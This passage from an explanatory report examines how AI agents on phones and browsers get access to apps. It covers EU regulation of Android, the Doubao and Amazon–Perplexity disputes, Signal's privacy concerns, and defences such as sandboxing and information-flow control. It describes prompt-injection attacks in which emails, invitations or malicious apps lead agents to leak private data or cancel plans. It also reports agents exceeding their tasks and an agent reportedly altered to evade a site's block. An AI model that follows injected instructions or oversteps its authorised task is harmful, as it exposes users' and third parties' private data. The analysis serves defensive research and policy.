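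Google can also temporarily suspend a certified agent from the restricted features, but paragraph 131 requires a "consistent body of evidence" that the agent has been engaging in practices that can cause immediate harm to users. Google's view across millions of phones best justifies an emergency power close to this one. Ribera Martínez objects that the measures do not specify how strong the evidence must be, and notes that Google's automated tools for disabling harmful apps have produced false alarms. Even a brief suspension could ruin a small provider if its customers switched to Gemini in the meantime.

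The wording also fits dishonest providers better than careless ones. Suppose researchers discover that an attacker can take over the dinner agent with an email, but nobody has yet done this to a real user. The start-up's failure to prevent it may not count as "engaging in practices", so Google might have to revoke the certificate on the grounds that the agent is no longer adequately hardened. A clear power to suspend an agent over a serious unrepaired flaw would be more useful, as long as Google had to apply it to Gemini as well.

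Bologa explains that users can opt out of the certification requirement for a particular service on their own device. Someone who has written an agent at home, or who prefers one from a developer that can't afford an assessment, could then give it access to the restricted features.

Kleidermacher and Liderman call loopholes like this "a gift to scammers". For example, a caller claiming to be from the bank's fraud department could tell a frightened customer to install a "security assistant" and switch off the certification requirement. The assistant could then operate the banking app, and certification would not prevent the crime because the scammer never applied for it.

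Removing the bypass would protect that customer but deny it to everyone with a legitimate reason to use it. A compulsory one-day wait might be a better compromise. It would probably do more than another warning, since such scams depend on hurrying the victim. Google would have to show that the delay was necessary and proportionate, because the decision generally bans unnecessary friction. Bologa wants independent experts to test whether the safeguards around the bypass can withstand this sort of abuse. The tests ought to take place before August 2027, rather than after thefts have begun.

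### Does openness conflict with the EU's own security law?

Google also argues that the Commission is undermining another European law, the Cyber Resilience Act (CRA). The CRA requires manufacturers to design security into digital products, sell them with secure default settings, and check that components from other companies do not weaken them. Kleidermacher and Liderman quote the testing company DEKRA, which sees a direct conflict between the two laws because the DMA opens powerful capabilities to outside agents while the CRA aims to minimize a device's exposure.

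DEKRA, whose cybersecurity director signed Google's post, sells the kind of testing that a certification scheme would require. It could expect work whether Google or an independent body had the final say, so its commercial interest doesn't clearly favour either side.

In its May response to the Commission's consultation on the draft Android measures, Apple (2026) also alleged conflicts with EU cybersecurity rules. It warned that voice-activated assistants could record audio by accident and that letting them read data and act in apps carried risks. Apple had an obvious reason to intervene in a case against its main competitor, because the Commission could later demand the same access to iOS.

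The DMA and the CRA are in tension, because an interface that only Gemini can use gives attackers fewer opportunities than one open to twenty agents of varying quality. Certification cannot remove that difference entirely, but Google can still obey both laws. It has already built these interfaces for its own assistant, and it could keep them closed to each outside agent until the user turns that agent on, which seems compatible with secure defaults. Bologa also notes that Article 8(1) of the DMA requires gatekeepers to comply with privacy and cybersecurity law while carrying out their other duties, so the order to open Android does not excuse Google from complying with the CRA.

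The Commission's published answer is that these laws continue to apply and that Google may take proportionate measures to protect its system. This is correct, but it leaves Google to decide how much additional exposure is acceptable in return for more competition. An engineer at Google who gets this wrong could displease one set of regulators or the other.

### Has Google kept too much control?

Google complains that it is losing control, but Ribera Martínez thinks the Commission has given too much control back to Google. The five restricted features cover most of what an assistant needs to understand the user's situation and act on it. A rival cannot match Gemini at the tasks that make an agent useful until it passes a process that Google designs.

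Ribera Martínez also finds the decision inconsistent with the Commission's treatment of Apple in 2025, when the choice of who benefits from Article 6(7) could not "be left to the discretion of the gatekeeper". Now Google may examine whether a developer has suitable policies and stays informed about new threats, which comes close to letting Google decide whether it trusts the developer. She thinks the most likely explanation is that the Commission regards agents as a different kind of risk from headphones and watches.

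If so, the Commission was right to change its approach. An agent can cancel a restaurant booking or send a private email to four people, which a badly made pair of headphones can't do. The narrow reading of "integrity" suited devices like headphones, but for agents it would exclude the most likely harms. The Commission should say openly that it has changed its approach, because Apple and other gatekeepers need to know which reading applies to them.

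Her criticism of how the Commission will supervise Google is harder to answer. The April draft required Google to provide specific application programming interfaces (APIs), the documented commands through which one program uses another. For instance, Google had to create or open an API through which a rival could register the sound of its own wake word. The final measures require only that rivals be able to do this, by whatever means Google chooses. An outside developer can test a documented API by calling it, but checking whether rivals have an equivalent ability takes much more investigation.

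The Commission has also reduced what outsiders will see. The draft would have required Google to supply public versions of all its progress reports, including monthly ones. Google now has to do so automatically only for the final report on each feature, and for the others only if the Commission asks. Ribera Martínez borrows a distinction from political science between "fire alarm" oversight, in which affected companies notice and report problems, and "police patrol" oversight, in which the regulator looks for problems itself. She expects the second to be slower and more expensive. Relying on it is also a strange choice for a regulator with limited staff, since Google's rivals would willingly read the monthly reports for free.

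Bologa's proposal would remedy part of this. An assistant seeking access would have to rearrange a meeting while assessors tried to make it fail. They might send it a malicious invitation, try to transfer data to a service the user had not approved, or, halfway through the task, withdraw its permission to read the calendar. The results would show which safeguards worked. Independent certifiers and the Commission could see the sensitive details. Google's own assistant would have to take the same tests wherever it has comparable abilities.

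Two assessors could then compare results instead of debating whether a developer seems trustworthy. The test would also make it harder for Google to fail a rival for a weakness that Gemini shares. Bologa cites an academic's report in Nature that ChatGPT sent emails from the academic's account after they had typed only "continue". An assessor could easily add that case to the test.

A fixed set of attacks will not be enough, because providers will prepare for the ones they know about and criminals will invent others, much as SafeBreach found a way round Gemini's strengthened defences. Assessors would have to keep changing the test and repeat it when a provider replaces its model. Four weeks at the start of the process does not allow for that.

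### Google goes to court

Google first responded to the July decision in *The DMA should not undercut security & privacy for Europeans*, saying the Commission had discounted "extensive evidence of user harm". On 28 September 2026, Alphabet and Google Ireland asked the EU's General Court to annul the Android decision in full or in part. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks regulation, lists the case as T-639/26. According to Telecompaper's *Google appeals EU orders on AI access and search data*, Google says the order would weaken privacy safeguards and create security risks for Europeans, and it has challenged a separate order to share search data on the same grounds.

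Challenging a Commission decision before the General Court does not automatically suspend it, so Google still has to publish its draft terms by 1 February. The court could clarify how far "integrity" covers the safety of users and their data. A broad reading would strengthen Google's case for vetting more of the features, while one as narrow as the Commission's in 2025 would give Google less room to do so and might even call the certification scheme into question.

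### Apple keeps Siri AI out of the EU

Apple has responded to the same article by withholding Siri AI from iPhones and iPads in the EU. It announced the decision when it unveiled the assistant in June, and gave no date for a later launch. Apple said regulators had rejected every proposal it made for introducing Siri AI under the DMA (Stan, 2026, *For the second time, Apple Intelligence is delayed in Europe*).

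One of Apple's ideas was a "Trusted System Agent". In Daring Fireball's *European Commission* (2026), the technology writer John Gruber says Apple presented it to the Commission in 2025 but has shared no technical details publicly. Without those details, outsiders can't tell whether it would give rivals the same abilities as Siri AI or a safer but weaker substitute. Gruber doubts the Commission would accept Apple's idea if it wants Apple to do anything close to what it has ordered Google to do.

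He thinks this partly because he believes the Android decision bars Google from imposing any checks on outside assistants, but he overlooks the certification scheme. Since the Commission has accepted eligibility conditions for agents on Android, Apple could reasonably ask for similar ones on iOS. If the Commission followed the Android model, Apple would still have to apply those conditions to Siri AI and let independent bodies share in the assessments.

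Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, discussed the dispute with Apple's Tim Cook in a video call on 30 June. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU tech chief and Tim Cook hold ‘constructive’ talks*, reports that Siri AI remained blocked on EU iPhones afterwards. By mid-August the Commission had published a Q&A on the dispute. Lefebvre (2026), in *Siri AI en Europe*, reports that the Q&A differs considerably from Apple's claim that the DMA prevents a launch.

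Article 6(7) allows Apple to launch Siri AI if it gives rivals equivalent access. Apple considers that condition unsafe and has chosen not to launch, so the law contributes to the delay but is not its only cause. The Commission can order Apple to give rivals the access its own assistant has, but it has much less power to make Apple release the assistant.

Any rule based on equal treatment has a weakness, because a platform owner can satisfy it either by giving rivals more access or by giving its own product less. If all agents are equally restricted, European users gain no choice of agents. Gruber suggests that Google might withdraw Gemini's deep integration from Android phones in the EU, although he is unsure whether the decision permits this. Google would find it harder than Apple did, because its customers already use Gemini and would notice the loss.

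Gruber thinks it more likely that Google will build everything and no major rival will use it. He notes that no company released its own browser engine for iPhones in the EU after the DMA forced Apple to allow them, because the EU market alone did not justify the expense. The comparison may be too pessimistic. Most people notice little difference when a browser has a new engine, whereas an agent that can reschedule a dinner does something its ordinary chatbot version cannot. OpenAI or Anthropic might think a European version worth the cost, particularly if other countries were likely to demand the same access later.

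## Can an app refuse an agent that the user has authorised?

Even if the platform owner gives an agent full access, the agent still has to work inside apps that belong to other companies. The EU's Android decision binds Google but not the restaurant whose booking app the dinner agent needs to use. If that app detects the agent and logs the user out, the agent can't change the Thursday booking. Companies in China and the United States have already refused agents that their own customers had chosen to use.

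### The Doubao phone

On 1 December 2025, ZTE launched the Nubia M153, a phone with ByteDance's Doubao assistant built in. It cost 3,499 yuan (about $495), and at first only developers and people in the industry could get one. A user could ask aloud for something that involved several apps, such as placing orders, tracking parcels from different shops or replying to messages, and the assistant would switch between them to do it.

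According to Ma (2025), in *What If ByteDance’s Doubao AI Smartphone Belonged to Tencent?*, ZTE signed the assistant with ZTE's private key. This made the assistant count as part of the operating system and allowed it to hold INJECT_EVENTS, the permission to simulate a user's taps. Developers of other apps on the phone had no say in this. Apps normally treat a tap as coming from the person holding the phone, but on the M153 it could also come from ByteDance's software.

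Some of China's biggest apps stopped working with the assistant within days. WeChat, Tencent's messaging and payments app, displayed an error about the "login environment" and logged users out. Agricultural Bank of China and China Construction Bank told customers in their apps to turn the assistant off before continuing. Alibaba's shopping site Taobao and its payments arm Alipay also blocked the phone, according to *China's Agentic AI Controversy* (Sacks, 2026). WeChat told Yicai Global that it had done nothing deliberate and that Doubao might have set off its security controls.

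This is plausible, because criminals who take over phones also simulate taps, and a system built to catch them would by default treat Doubao the same way. But it can explain only the first few days, because once Tencent knew which software was causing the alarm, the company could choose whether to allow it.

ByteDance answered on 3 December that the assistant used the permission only with the user's explicit consent. It said the assistant would not make payments or verify someone's identity, and that ByteDance did not store screen content in the cloud or train models on it. ByteDance soon retreated further by restricting the assistant's use in banking and payment apps, in some games, and in schemes that reward people for being active in an app.

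Even a user's full consent in ByteDance's settings did not solve the banks' problem, because a bank receives only a tap, with nothing to show who made it. If the customer later denies approving an action, the bank can't tell whether the agent made a mistake, a thief had the phone or the customer is lying.

It is also doubtful that users fully understood what they were consenting to. Sacks describes a widely shared video in which someone found their bank balance visible on other devices logged in to the same Doubao account. The video suggested that financial information was travelling further than the user expected, but it could not have shown whether ByteDance kept the data, because a balance can pass through a server without being stored there. The original video has since disappeared.

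Other assistants have raised similar concerns. Sacks also reports a study by a Chinese think tank, the Nanfang Compliance Technology Research Institute, of six phones whose AI agents used accessibility permissions. The agents could see bank card passwords and chat logs, and could click and swipe without notifying the user. Some phones turned the permission off after the task, but others turned it on to hail a ride and then left it on. These results give app developers good reason to be wary of an agent even if its provider is honest.

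### Requiring the app's consent as well

On the day the phone went on sale, the Cloud Computing Standards and Open Source Promotion Committee, a Chinese industry body, published guidelines on how agents should interact with apps. Yicai Global reports that the guidelines prohibit an agent from simulating the user's behaviour to get past another app's verification measures. They also refer to dual authorisation, meaning that both the user and the app must agree before an agent acts in that app. The guidelines are not law, although the Chinese government issued its own opinions on agents in 2026.

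In the dinner example, the user would authorise the agent to change the booking, and the restaurant app would separately accept the agent. Structured integration already gives the app part of this control, because the developer chooses which functions to expose. But newer versions of Android hide the calling agent's identity, so the developer can't refuse a particular agent. Screen automation doesn't require the app's agreement.

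Full dual authorisation would need a reliable way for an agent to show the app who made it and which user it is acting for. Engineers are working on identity credentials for this purpose, but the committee acknowledged that a robust mechanism would take time to build. Until then, an app that wants to respect the user's choice can't easily tell which agents the user has authorised, and the easiest way to stay safe is to block everything that doesn't behave like a person.

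The best argument for giving apps some control over agents' access is that apps have to protect accounts. A bank's security system looks for signs that somebody other than the customer is operating the phone. If it ignores those signs whenever an agent might be responsible, it will also ignore them when a fraudster has talked the customer into installing remote-control software. A bank that can recognise a legitimate agent doesn't have to choose between allowing agents and detecting fraud. It could let the agent read a balance and still ask the customer to approve a transfer in person.

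The argument against letting apps refuse is that people have always been free to delegate. Someone can ask an assistant or a relative to rebook a table, and the restaurant usually can't object. An app that can block any agent can also block those that would help its customers find a better price elsewhere.

Ma thinks the Doubao dispute was really about this kind of control. ByteDance and Tencent have long competed for users' attention. A user who tells Doubao to order lunch no longer sees an app's home page or promotions, so the app loses much of that user's value. Sang Jitao, a professor at Beijing Jiaotong University, told a forum in Beijing that the phone had "taken a bite out of someone else's cake". Zhou Jingping, chief security officer of the security firm Knownsec, told Yicai Global that internet companies regard user data as their lifeline and are reluctant to give outsiders such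 high-level access.

Ma imagines that Tencent had launched the phone instead. Many Chinese apps depend on WeChat for logins, payments and new customers, so they would probably have cooperated with Tencent's assistant. This thought experiment doesn't prove that WeChat acted in bad faith, and Ma accepts that Doubao crossed security limits that many developers had set. But the thought experiment suggests a practical test, which is whether an app would accept a competitor's agent that met the same security standard as its own.

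Sacks gives some evidence of how companies might do on that test. Alipay, which blocked Doubao, has its own portal that lets agents reach food delivery and financial services. Weeks before the Doubao launch, WeChat users reported that Tencent may have stopped Huawei's assistant from starting calls. Neither example rules out a security motive, because a company can supervise its own portal more closely than an outside agent's simulated taps. But in both cases, the safer arrangement also keeps the customer with the incumbent.

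### WeChat lets agents in on its own terms

In 2026, WeChat made an agent-to-agent arrangement with phone makers. In such an arrangement, the phone's assistant sends a request to the app's own agent instead of operating the app itself. The app's agent does the work and returns a result. For example, to tell four friends that dinner has moved to Friday, the assistant would pass the message to WeChat's agent to send. The assistant would not need to open the chats, so it would not see the friends' other messages.

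This also addresses the banks' objection to Doubao, because the app can identify requests from an agent and apply suitable checks. It also gives the assistant much narrower access than INJECT_EVENTS does. An attacker who took over the phone's assistant with a hidden instruction could still make it send a harmful request, but only one that the app's agent accepts.

The disadvantage is that the app decides which requests to accept. WeChat could agree to send a message but refuse to search old conversations for the restaurant a friend once recommended. Ma foresaw something similar for Tencent's imaginary phone, where WeChat would receive the assistant's command and open the right mini program, a small app that runs inside WeChat. Ma expected other companies to gain customers this way but become "vassal states" of WeChat, because their services and data would sit within its system.

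A deal between WeChat and phone makers also does little for a start-up that has no deal with either. The start-up now needs WeChat's approval as well as a device maker's. Dual authorisation would be fairer if apps had to publish their conditions and accept any agent that met them, as Google must do with certification in the EU.

### Amazon takes Perplexity to court

In a dispute between Amazon and the AI company Perplexity, American courts have considered whether a website can refuse an agent. Perplexity's Comet browser runs on the user's computer and includes an optional agent called the Assistant. When a user asks the Assistant to find something on Amazon, it takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on what to do next.

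Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive that it would not allow his company's agents in its store. According to the complaint, as summarised in PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, Amazon put up a technical barrier on 19 August 2025, and within 24 hours Perplexity released a version of Comet that evaded it. Perplexity disputes that it knowingly changed how the Assistant identified itself.

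The dispute was mainly about whether the Assistant should identify itself. A browser sends each website a short label, the user-agent string, which describes the software making the request. Perplexity chose not to use a label that would reveal when the Assistant was active. In a letter of 31 October, Amazon (2025) complained that this interfered with its efforts to manage security risks, and that Perplexity, under its own terms, could collect passwords and payment details while disclaiming responsibility for keeping them safe. But a label identifying the Assistant would also have let Amazon block it, so Perplexity had an obvious reason not to use one.

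Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US law against hacking, and under a similar Californian law. To win under the CFAA, Amazon had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, obtained information by doing so and caused losses of at least $5,000 within a year.

Its best precedent was Facebook's 2016 case against Power Ventures, a company that showed people their contacts from several social networks on one page. Users had let Power Ventures into their accounts, but Facebook had told it to stop. The outcome, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), was that a platform can revoke an outside company's access even if users have handed over their login details, and that the company breaks the law if it carries on.

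On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney of the federal district court in Northern California applied the same reasoning to Comet and ordered Perplexity to keep the Assistant out of customers' Amazon accounts. She found strong evidence that it entered those accounts with the user's permission but without Amazon's. Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State, Federal Law* (2026) notes that she sided with Amazon on whose permission counted. Her order was a preliminary injunction, which is temporary and based on who seems likely to win. Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reports that the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, paused the order within about a week, so it never took full effect.

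### Why the appeals court reversed the order

On 4 August 2026, the Ninth Circuit cancelled the injunction. Judge Smith (2026) wrote for a three-judge panel in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* that Amazon was unlikely to show that Perplexity had "accessed" its computers. Perplexity's servers exchanged data with the user's computer, and only the user's browser communicated with Amazon. The CFAA applies to a person or company that accesses a computer, and the Assistant is neither. The court viewed it as a tool with which the user entered Amazon's store.

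The panel said Power Ventures didn't settle the matter because the court in that 2016 case had assumed that the company accessed Facebook's computers and had mostly discussed authorisation. The panel also relied on a rule that courts should read an ambiguous criminal law in favour of the accused. It reasoned that if Perplexity were a hacker, customers who used Comet might be guilty of helping it, and that Congress was unlikely to have wanted that.

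Because Amazon's claim failed on access, the court did not decide the most important question in the case, whether a user's permission is enough when the site objects. In *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, McCarthy (2026) welcomes the decision but notes that it did not overturn Power Ventures, as some people had hoped it would.

The decision therefore depends heavily on how Perplexity built Comet. Gemini's remote browser runs on Google's servers instead, so Google's computers contact the website and Google would find it harder to argue that only the user had gained access. Customers might not notice the difference between the two designs, and the remote one isn't necessarily more dangerous. The judges said that a different record might show Perplexity controlling the Assistant closely enough to count as gaining access.

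Eric Goldman, a law professor who added comments to McCarthy's post, expects later courts to examine how much a provider does to help its users. At some point that nobody has yet defined, the provider would become the one legally responsible for the access. Goldman predicts inconsistent judgments and high legal costs, which large providers can bear more easily than small ones.

The court also found Amazon's evidence of danger weak. Amazon's expert had described security risks in Comet, but Perplexity argued that the expert could not fully reproduce them and that any real ones had been fixed. Only one of the risks involved a shopping website, which wasn't Amazon's. The finding shows that a company asking a court to exclude an agent on security grounds should bring evidence of what the agent does on the company's own site. Comet may still have been unsafe, since prompt injection affects browser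 agents in general.

Civil liberties groups had supported Perplexity for reasons beyond shopping. The Knight Institute and the American Civil Liberties Union filed a brief warning that Amazon's reading of the law would discourage journalists and researchers from using automated tools to study websites (Knight Institute, *Amazon v. Perplexity AI*, 2026). The digital rights group EFF called the decision legally and technically correct, because users operate the tool.

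### Amazon turns to its terms of service

Amazon petitioned the court to reconsider its decision. It argued that website owners are "best positioned" to guard against rogue actions by agents and that the decision weakened their ability to do so, according to MLex's *Amazon asks US appeals court to revisit case against Perplexity AI* (2026). The court refused on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

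In a footnote to the August decision, the judges wrote that Amazon could still regulate access through the terms its customers agree to. Amazon began doing this on 20 September with Muse, Meta's agent. Constantin (2026) reports in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* that customers who sent Muse to shop saw a message that an unauthorised agent was violating the store's conditions of use. The next day, Amazon filed an amended complaint against Perplexity that also relied on contract law.

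In its new complaint, Amazon accuses Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something that was inconsistent with what Perplexity's servers did. If Amazon can prove that the servers did more than the judges understood, it might be able to revive the hacking claim too, because the August decision applied only to the facts then before the court. At the end of September, the injunction was no longer in force, Amazon's new claims were undecided, and no court had issued a final judgment on the Assistant.

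Amazon's agreement is with its customers, so if an agent breaks the terms, the customer may be the one in breach of contract. Goldman asks what legal risk this creates for Perplexity's users. Amazon has little to gain from suing its customers, but it could close their accounts, and they could lose years of order history for using a browser they had good reason to think was legal.

Amazon spokesperson Lara Hendrickson compared agents to food delivery apps, which she said should respect a restaurant's decision about whether to take part. The comparison works fairly well for a delivery company that resells the restaurant's meals under its own brand, but it is less convincing for an agent that books one table for one customer, which is more like a personal assistant making a phone call.

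Amazon also said that Muse does not identify itself and appears to capture customers' login details. Meta had said at Muse's launch that the agent can use passwords without seeing them, because they are kept in secure storage. The companies could settle the dispute over login details with a technical inspection. Amazon has the better argument on identification, because a shop that can't tell an agent from a customer can't look for agents that are malfunctioning.

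But Amazon also has a lot of money at stake. It earned about $68.6 billion from advertising in 2025 and has blocked dozens of outside agents, including ChatGPT, while building its own shopping assistant, Rufus, according to PYMNTS's *Perplexity Asks Federal Court to Lift Amazon Shopping Agent Ban*. Perplexity told the court that agents "don't have eyeballs" for Amazon's advertisements. Any agent that goes straight to the product, however secure, will reduce the money a shop makes from customers looking around.

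Goldman sees no easy answer. Website owners need the power to block hostile traffic, but they will also claim more of that power than they need. One sensible compromise would require agents to identify themselves and stop large sites from refusing an agent merely because it belongs to a competitor. Perplexity would then lose its best excuse for hiding the Assistant. Amazon could still block an agent that had mishandled passwords or flooded its servers, but it would have to give its reason.

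### Signal and the other end of the conversation

Signal, a messaging app run by a non-profit, has a different reason for wanting to refuse agents. It uses end-to-end encryption, which scrambles each message on the sender's phone and unscrambles it only on the recipient's. Signal cannot read the messages that pass through its servers, and neither can a telephone company or government that intercepts them.

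An agent can read a message without breaking this encryption, because it reads the recipient's screen after the phone has decrypted the text. The text then enters the agent's context with everything else on the screen. If the agent's model runs on a server, the text leaves the phone in a form that the server can process. Sacks quotes Signal's president, Meredith Whittaker, who warned at the SXSW conference in 2025 that agents threaten to break the "blood-brain barrier" between apps and the operating system.

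The people most affected by an agent's access may not know about it. Suppose one of the four dinner guests writes on Signal that she can't come on Friday because she is having chemotherapy. She chose an encrypted app and may have set the message to disappear after a day. If her friend's agent reads the message to work out who is coming, her diagnosis could reach the agent provider's server and stay in the agent's memory after the message has gone. She never agreed to this, and the app doesn't show her that her friend uses an agent.

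Signal's encryption still works against an eavesdropper on the network, so it is too strong to say that an agent "defeats" it. Encryption has also never protected people from those they write to, since a friend could always take a screenshot or repeat the news. But a friend who passes on a secret decides to do so, while an agent may copy every conversation it opens as part of an ordinary errand. The agent also creates a new place where a hacker or a police force could look for messages that Signal can't supply.

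Platform owners reply that they can process this information safely, as Apple claims for Siri AI and its Private Cloud Compute servers. If Apple is right, a guest's message is much safer with Siri AI than with an agent that stores screenshots on an ordinary server. Microsoft faced similar criticism in 2024 over Recall, a Windows feature that regularly saves pictures of the screen so that users can search them. It made the feature optional and encrypted the saved pictures. These measures make theft harder, but only the device's user, not the guest, gets to choose.

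Signal wants platform owners to keep agents out of an app unless its developer has opted in. It also wants them to be much more open about what agents read and where the data goes, and to stop deploying agents in ways that leave private messages in databases that malware could steal. The first demand would require authorisation from both the user and the developer, with refusal as the default. Android already works this way for structured integration, but not for screen automation.

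Letting developers block agents would benefit Amazon and WeChat as much as Signal. Amazon could block agents from its store by default and would no longer need a court order. Signal might get most of what it wants from a narrower rule, under which platform owners let developers block agents from private conversations, where people other than the user have an interest, but not from product searches or the user's own order history. Someone would have to decide which parts of an app such as WeChat, which contains both, developers could block.

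### Hiding the screen

Developers can already make it harder for an agent to see their apps. On Android, an app can mark a window as secure, which keeps it out of ordinary screenshots and recordings. An agent that works from screenshots then gets a blank image. Banks often protect pages that show account details this way.

In May 2025, Signal used a similar method against Recall. It turned on a setting in its Windows 11 app that marks the window as protected content, as film services do to prevent copying, so Recall cannot save the conversation. Signal said Microsoft had given it no better option, since Windows had no setting that let developers exclude their apps from Recall.

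The method can cause problems for people with disabilities. Signal warned that screen readers and magnifiers might not work properly with the protection on, so it let users turn it off. A blind user may therefore have to choose between reading messages and keeping them out of Recall, while a sighted user loses very little by leaving it on. The protection also prevents people from taking their own screenshots, which they may need as evidence of threats or harassment.

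On Android, a secure window blocks pictures of the screen, but an accessibility service can still read the underlying text, so screen readers keep working. An agent registered as an accessibility service can read it too. Android 14 gave developers a more precise control by letting them mark parts of an app as sensitive, so that only services declared as tools for people with disabilities can read those parts. This serves blind users better than hiding everything, but it blocks agents only if Google stops them from falsely declaring themselves to be such tools.

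These settings offer little protection against an agent that the device maker has built into the system. The operating system enforces them, and a device maker can grant its own software a separate Android permission to capture protected windows. A bank's app on a phone like the M153 can request that the system hide an account page, but the company that decides whether to do so may also have chosen the agent.

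## Can technical controls keep an agent to its task?

An app that hides its screen protects only its own data, and an agent built into the phone may still be able to see the screen. Controls in the operating system, or in the software around the model, could limit what an agent does in every app. Phones already have permissions, but these don't depend on the task or restrict what the agent does with data it has read. An agent allowed to read email to find a restaurant's name can also read the rest of the mailbox and type any of it into another app.

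### How often data reaches the wrong app

In November 2026, Wu and colleagues measured how serious this gap is. Like the shopping app that demanded "refund account verification", their malicious apps withheld an ordinary result until the agent supplied private data from elsewhere on the phone. The 83 scenarios covered 11 kinds of data, including contacts, photos, location and health records. They ran on a Pixel phone with Android 17, an iPhone with iOS 27 and a Huawei phone with HarmonyOS.

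The team ran nine agents, including Open-AutoGLM, Mobile-Agent-v3 and AppClaw, with five models: GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.7 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5, Qwen3-VL and DeepSeek-V4. An attack counted as successful only if the agent went beyond its task and the malicious app obtained the planted data.

This happened in 13,835 of 14,650 runs, or 94.4%. The rates were 94.0% on Android, 94.4% on iOS and 96.0% on HarmonyOS, so the problem is not limited to one company's platform. Even when the sandbox kept an app's stored data private, agents read that data off the screen and retyped it into the malicious app in 93% of runs.

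The 815 unsuccessful runs are only slightly reassuring, because the agent refused or cancelled in only 357 of them. In the other 458, it got stuck or ran out of steps. Agents also gave away data unnecessarily. When the researchers took cases in which the attack had worked and made the data optional, the agent still supplied it about half the time.

Four malware scanners flagged none of the malicious apps they could process. App store reviewers will probably struggle to catch these apps too, because the apps contain only ordinary forms, sharing functions and permission requests, and the agent carries out the harmful actions.

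The 94% figure applies once someone has installed such an app and sent an agent into it. It doesn't measure how many such apps exist. The nine agents tested did not include Siri AI, Google's Gemini assistant or Doubao. Still, the result was so consistent across agents and platforms that any provider claiming to be an exception ought to publish a similar test.

### Isolation

One response is to run the agent in an environment where it can reach less. On a computer, the agent can have its own account, with separate files and logins, and the user can share only selected folders with it. On a phone, the apps it operates can run on a virtual screen, so it doesn't see private messages that pop up on the real one. An agent that needs to run code can do so in a container, a sealed working area that the system can wipe afterwards. Zhao and colleagues built a modified Android system with both virtual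 screens and a container that returns only results to the agent's context.

The system checks what the agent is trying to access and blocks anything the agent is not permitted to use. This works well against the largest losses. An agent in a separate account cannot copy ten years of correspondence if that account has no access to it, whether the agent's provider is dishonest or the agent has made a mistake.

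Isolation is much less useful once the agent has access to what it needs for the job. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026), a paper on agents that run on developers' computers, calls sandboxing the most common defence but notes that it adds no protection inside the sandbox. The dinner agent needs email, the calendar, messages and a booking app, so the user's secrets and a stranger's instructions both end up inside the sandbox. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) gives the example of a sandbox that permits email, where an injected instruction can send private data out in a plausible-looking message.

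The separation between apps on a phone also has gaps. *(A)I Sees What You Don't* (2026) lists several on Android: one app can draw over another, apps can use shared storage, and accessibility services can observe every app. Some outside agents make this worse by controlling the phone through the Android Debug Bridge, a developer tool that removes barriers that protect ordinary users.

### Access for one task at a time

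Under least privilege, a program gets only the access its current task needs, and only for as long as the task needs it. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) tests a simple version called Tool Filter. Before the agent starts work, the model reads the user's request and picks the tools it will need, and the agent can't use the rest. A stranger's email can't influence the choice because the agent hasn't read it yet.

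The researchers used AgentDojo, a standard test with 97 user tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack accounts, and 36 tasks that an attacker tries to make the agent carry out. By their own count, an unprotected agent running on GPT-4o carried out the attacker's task 152 times. With Tool Filter, the number fell to 20.

That is a large improvement for such a simple measure, but it can't stop an attack that uses the same tools as the task. The dinner agent has to send messages, and an attacker may need only that. Narrower permissions would help, such as letting the agent write only to the four guests and pay no more than €50.

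*AgenticOS* (2026) proposes that the operating system restrict an agent to capabilities generated from a declaration of its task. The declaration is hard to write because nobody may know in advance what the task will require. For example, a user might ask an agent to move a dinner booking to Friday, when the restaurant turns out to be full. A strict declaration would cover changing the existing booking but not paying a deposit at another restaurant. The agent would then have to stop and ask, or the system would have to grant more access than the task seemed to need.

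Wu and colleagues tested a related check on phones that blocks permission grants and data transfers outside the user's task. It reduced the attacker's success rate from 94% to 66%. The rate dropped to 44% when the malicious app tried to gain a permission, but stayed at 80% when it tried to get the agent to retype data. Agents routinely fill in forms, so a form that requests too much data is hard to distinguish from an ordinary one.

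### A rule for where data may go

Information-flow control follows the data instead of restricting the tools. Every piece of data has a label, and the label determines who may read it. If R(L) is the set of readers that label L allows, the rule is:

Data with label L may reach recipient r only if r ∈ R(L).

When the agent combines two pieces of data, the result may go only to people allowed to read both, so its readers are R(L₁) ∩ R(L₂). Costa and colleagues suggest that an email's readers should be its sender and recipients, because a computer can identify them without understanding the text.

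Suppose the four dinner guests are Clara, Ben, Dana and Emil, and Clara has told the user in a private email that she is having chemotherapy. A stranger has sent the user an invitation to a public event on Friday evening whose description contains hidden instructions to the agent. The agent then starts moving the dinner.

1. It reads the dinner emails to find the restaurant and the guests. The permitted readers are {user, Clara, Ben, Dana, Emil}.
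2. It checks Friday evening in the calendar and reads the stranger's invitation. Anyone may read an invitation to a public event, so its label allows everyone. The hidden instructions are now in the agent's context.
3. Following those instructions, it tries to forward Clara's private email to the stranger without opening it. The permitted readers are {user, Clara}. The stranger is not in the set, so the system blocks the flow.
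4. The hidden text also tells the agent to write to the guests that the dinner is off. The agent never opened Clara's private email, so this message draws only on the dinner emails and the invitation. Its permitted readers are {user, Clara, Ben, Dana, Emil} ∩ everyone, which is the same five people. All four recipients are in the set, so the system sends the message.

The rule kept Clara's diagnosis private but did not stop a stranger from cancelling the dinner. It would work the same way without an attacker. The rule would block a message to the guests that explained the new date by quoting the user's emails with a divorce lawyer, but it would not block one that gave the wrong day because the agent had confused Friday with Saturday.

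Costa and colleagues say that this rule alone limits the damage from prompt injection but does not prevent it. They therefore add a second label, which marks data as trusted or untrusted. Anything that depends on untrusted data also becomes untrusted. The agent may take a consequential action, such as sending a message, only if the decision is based on trusted data.

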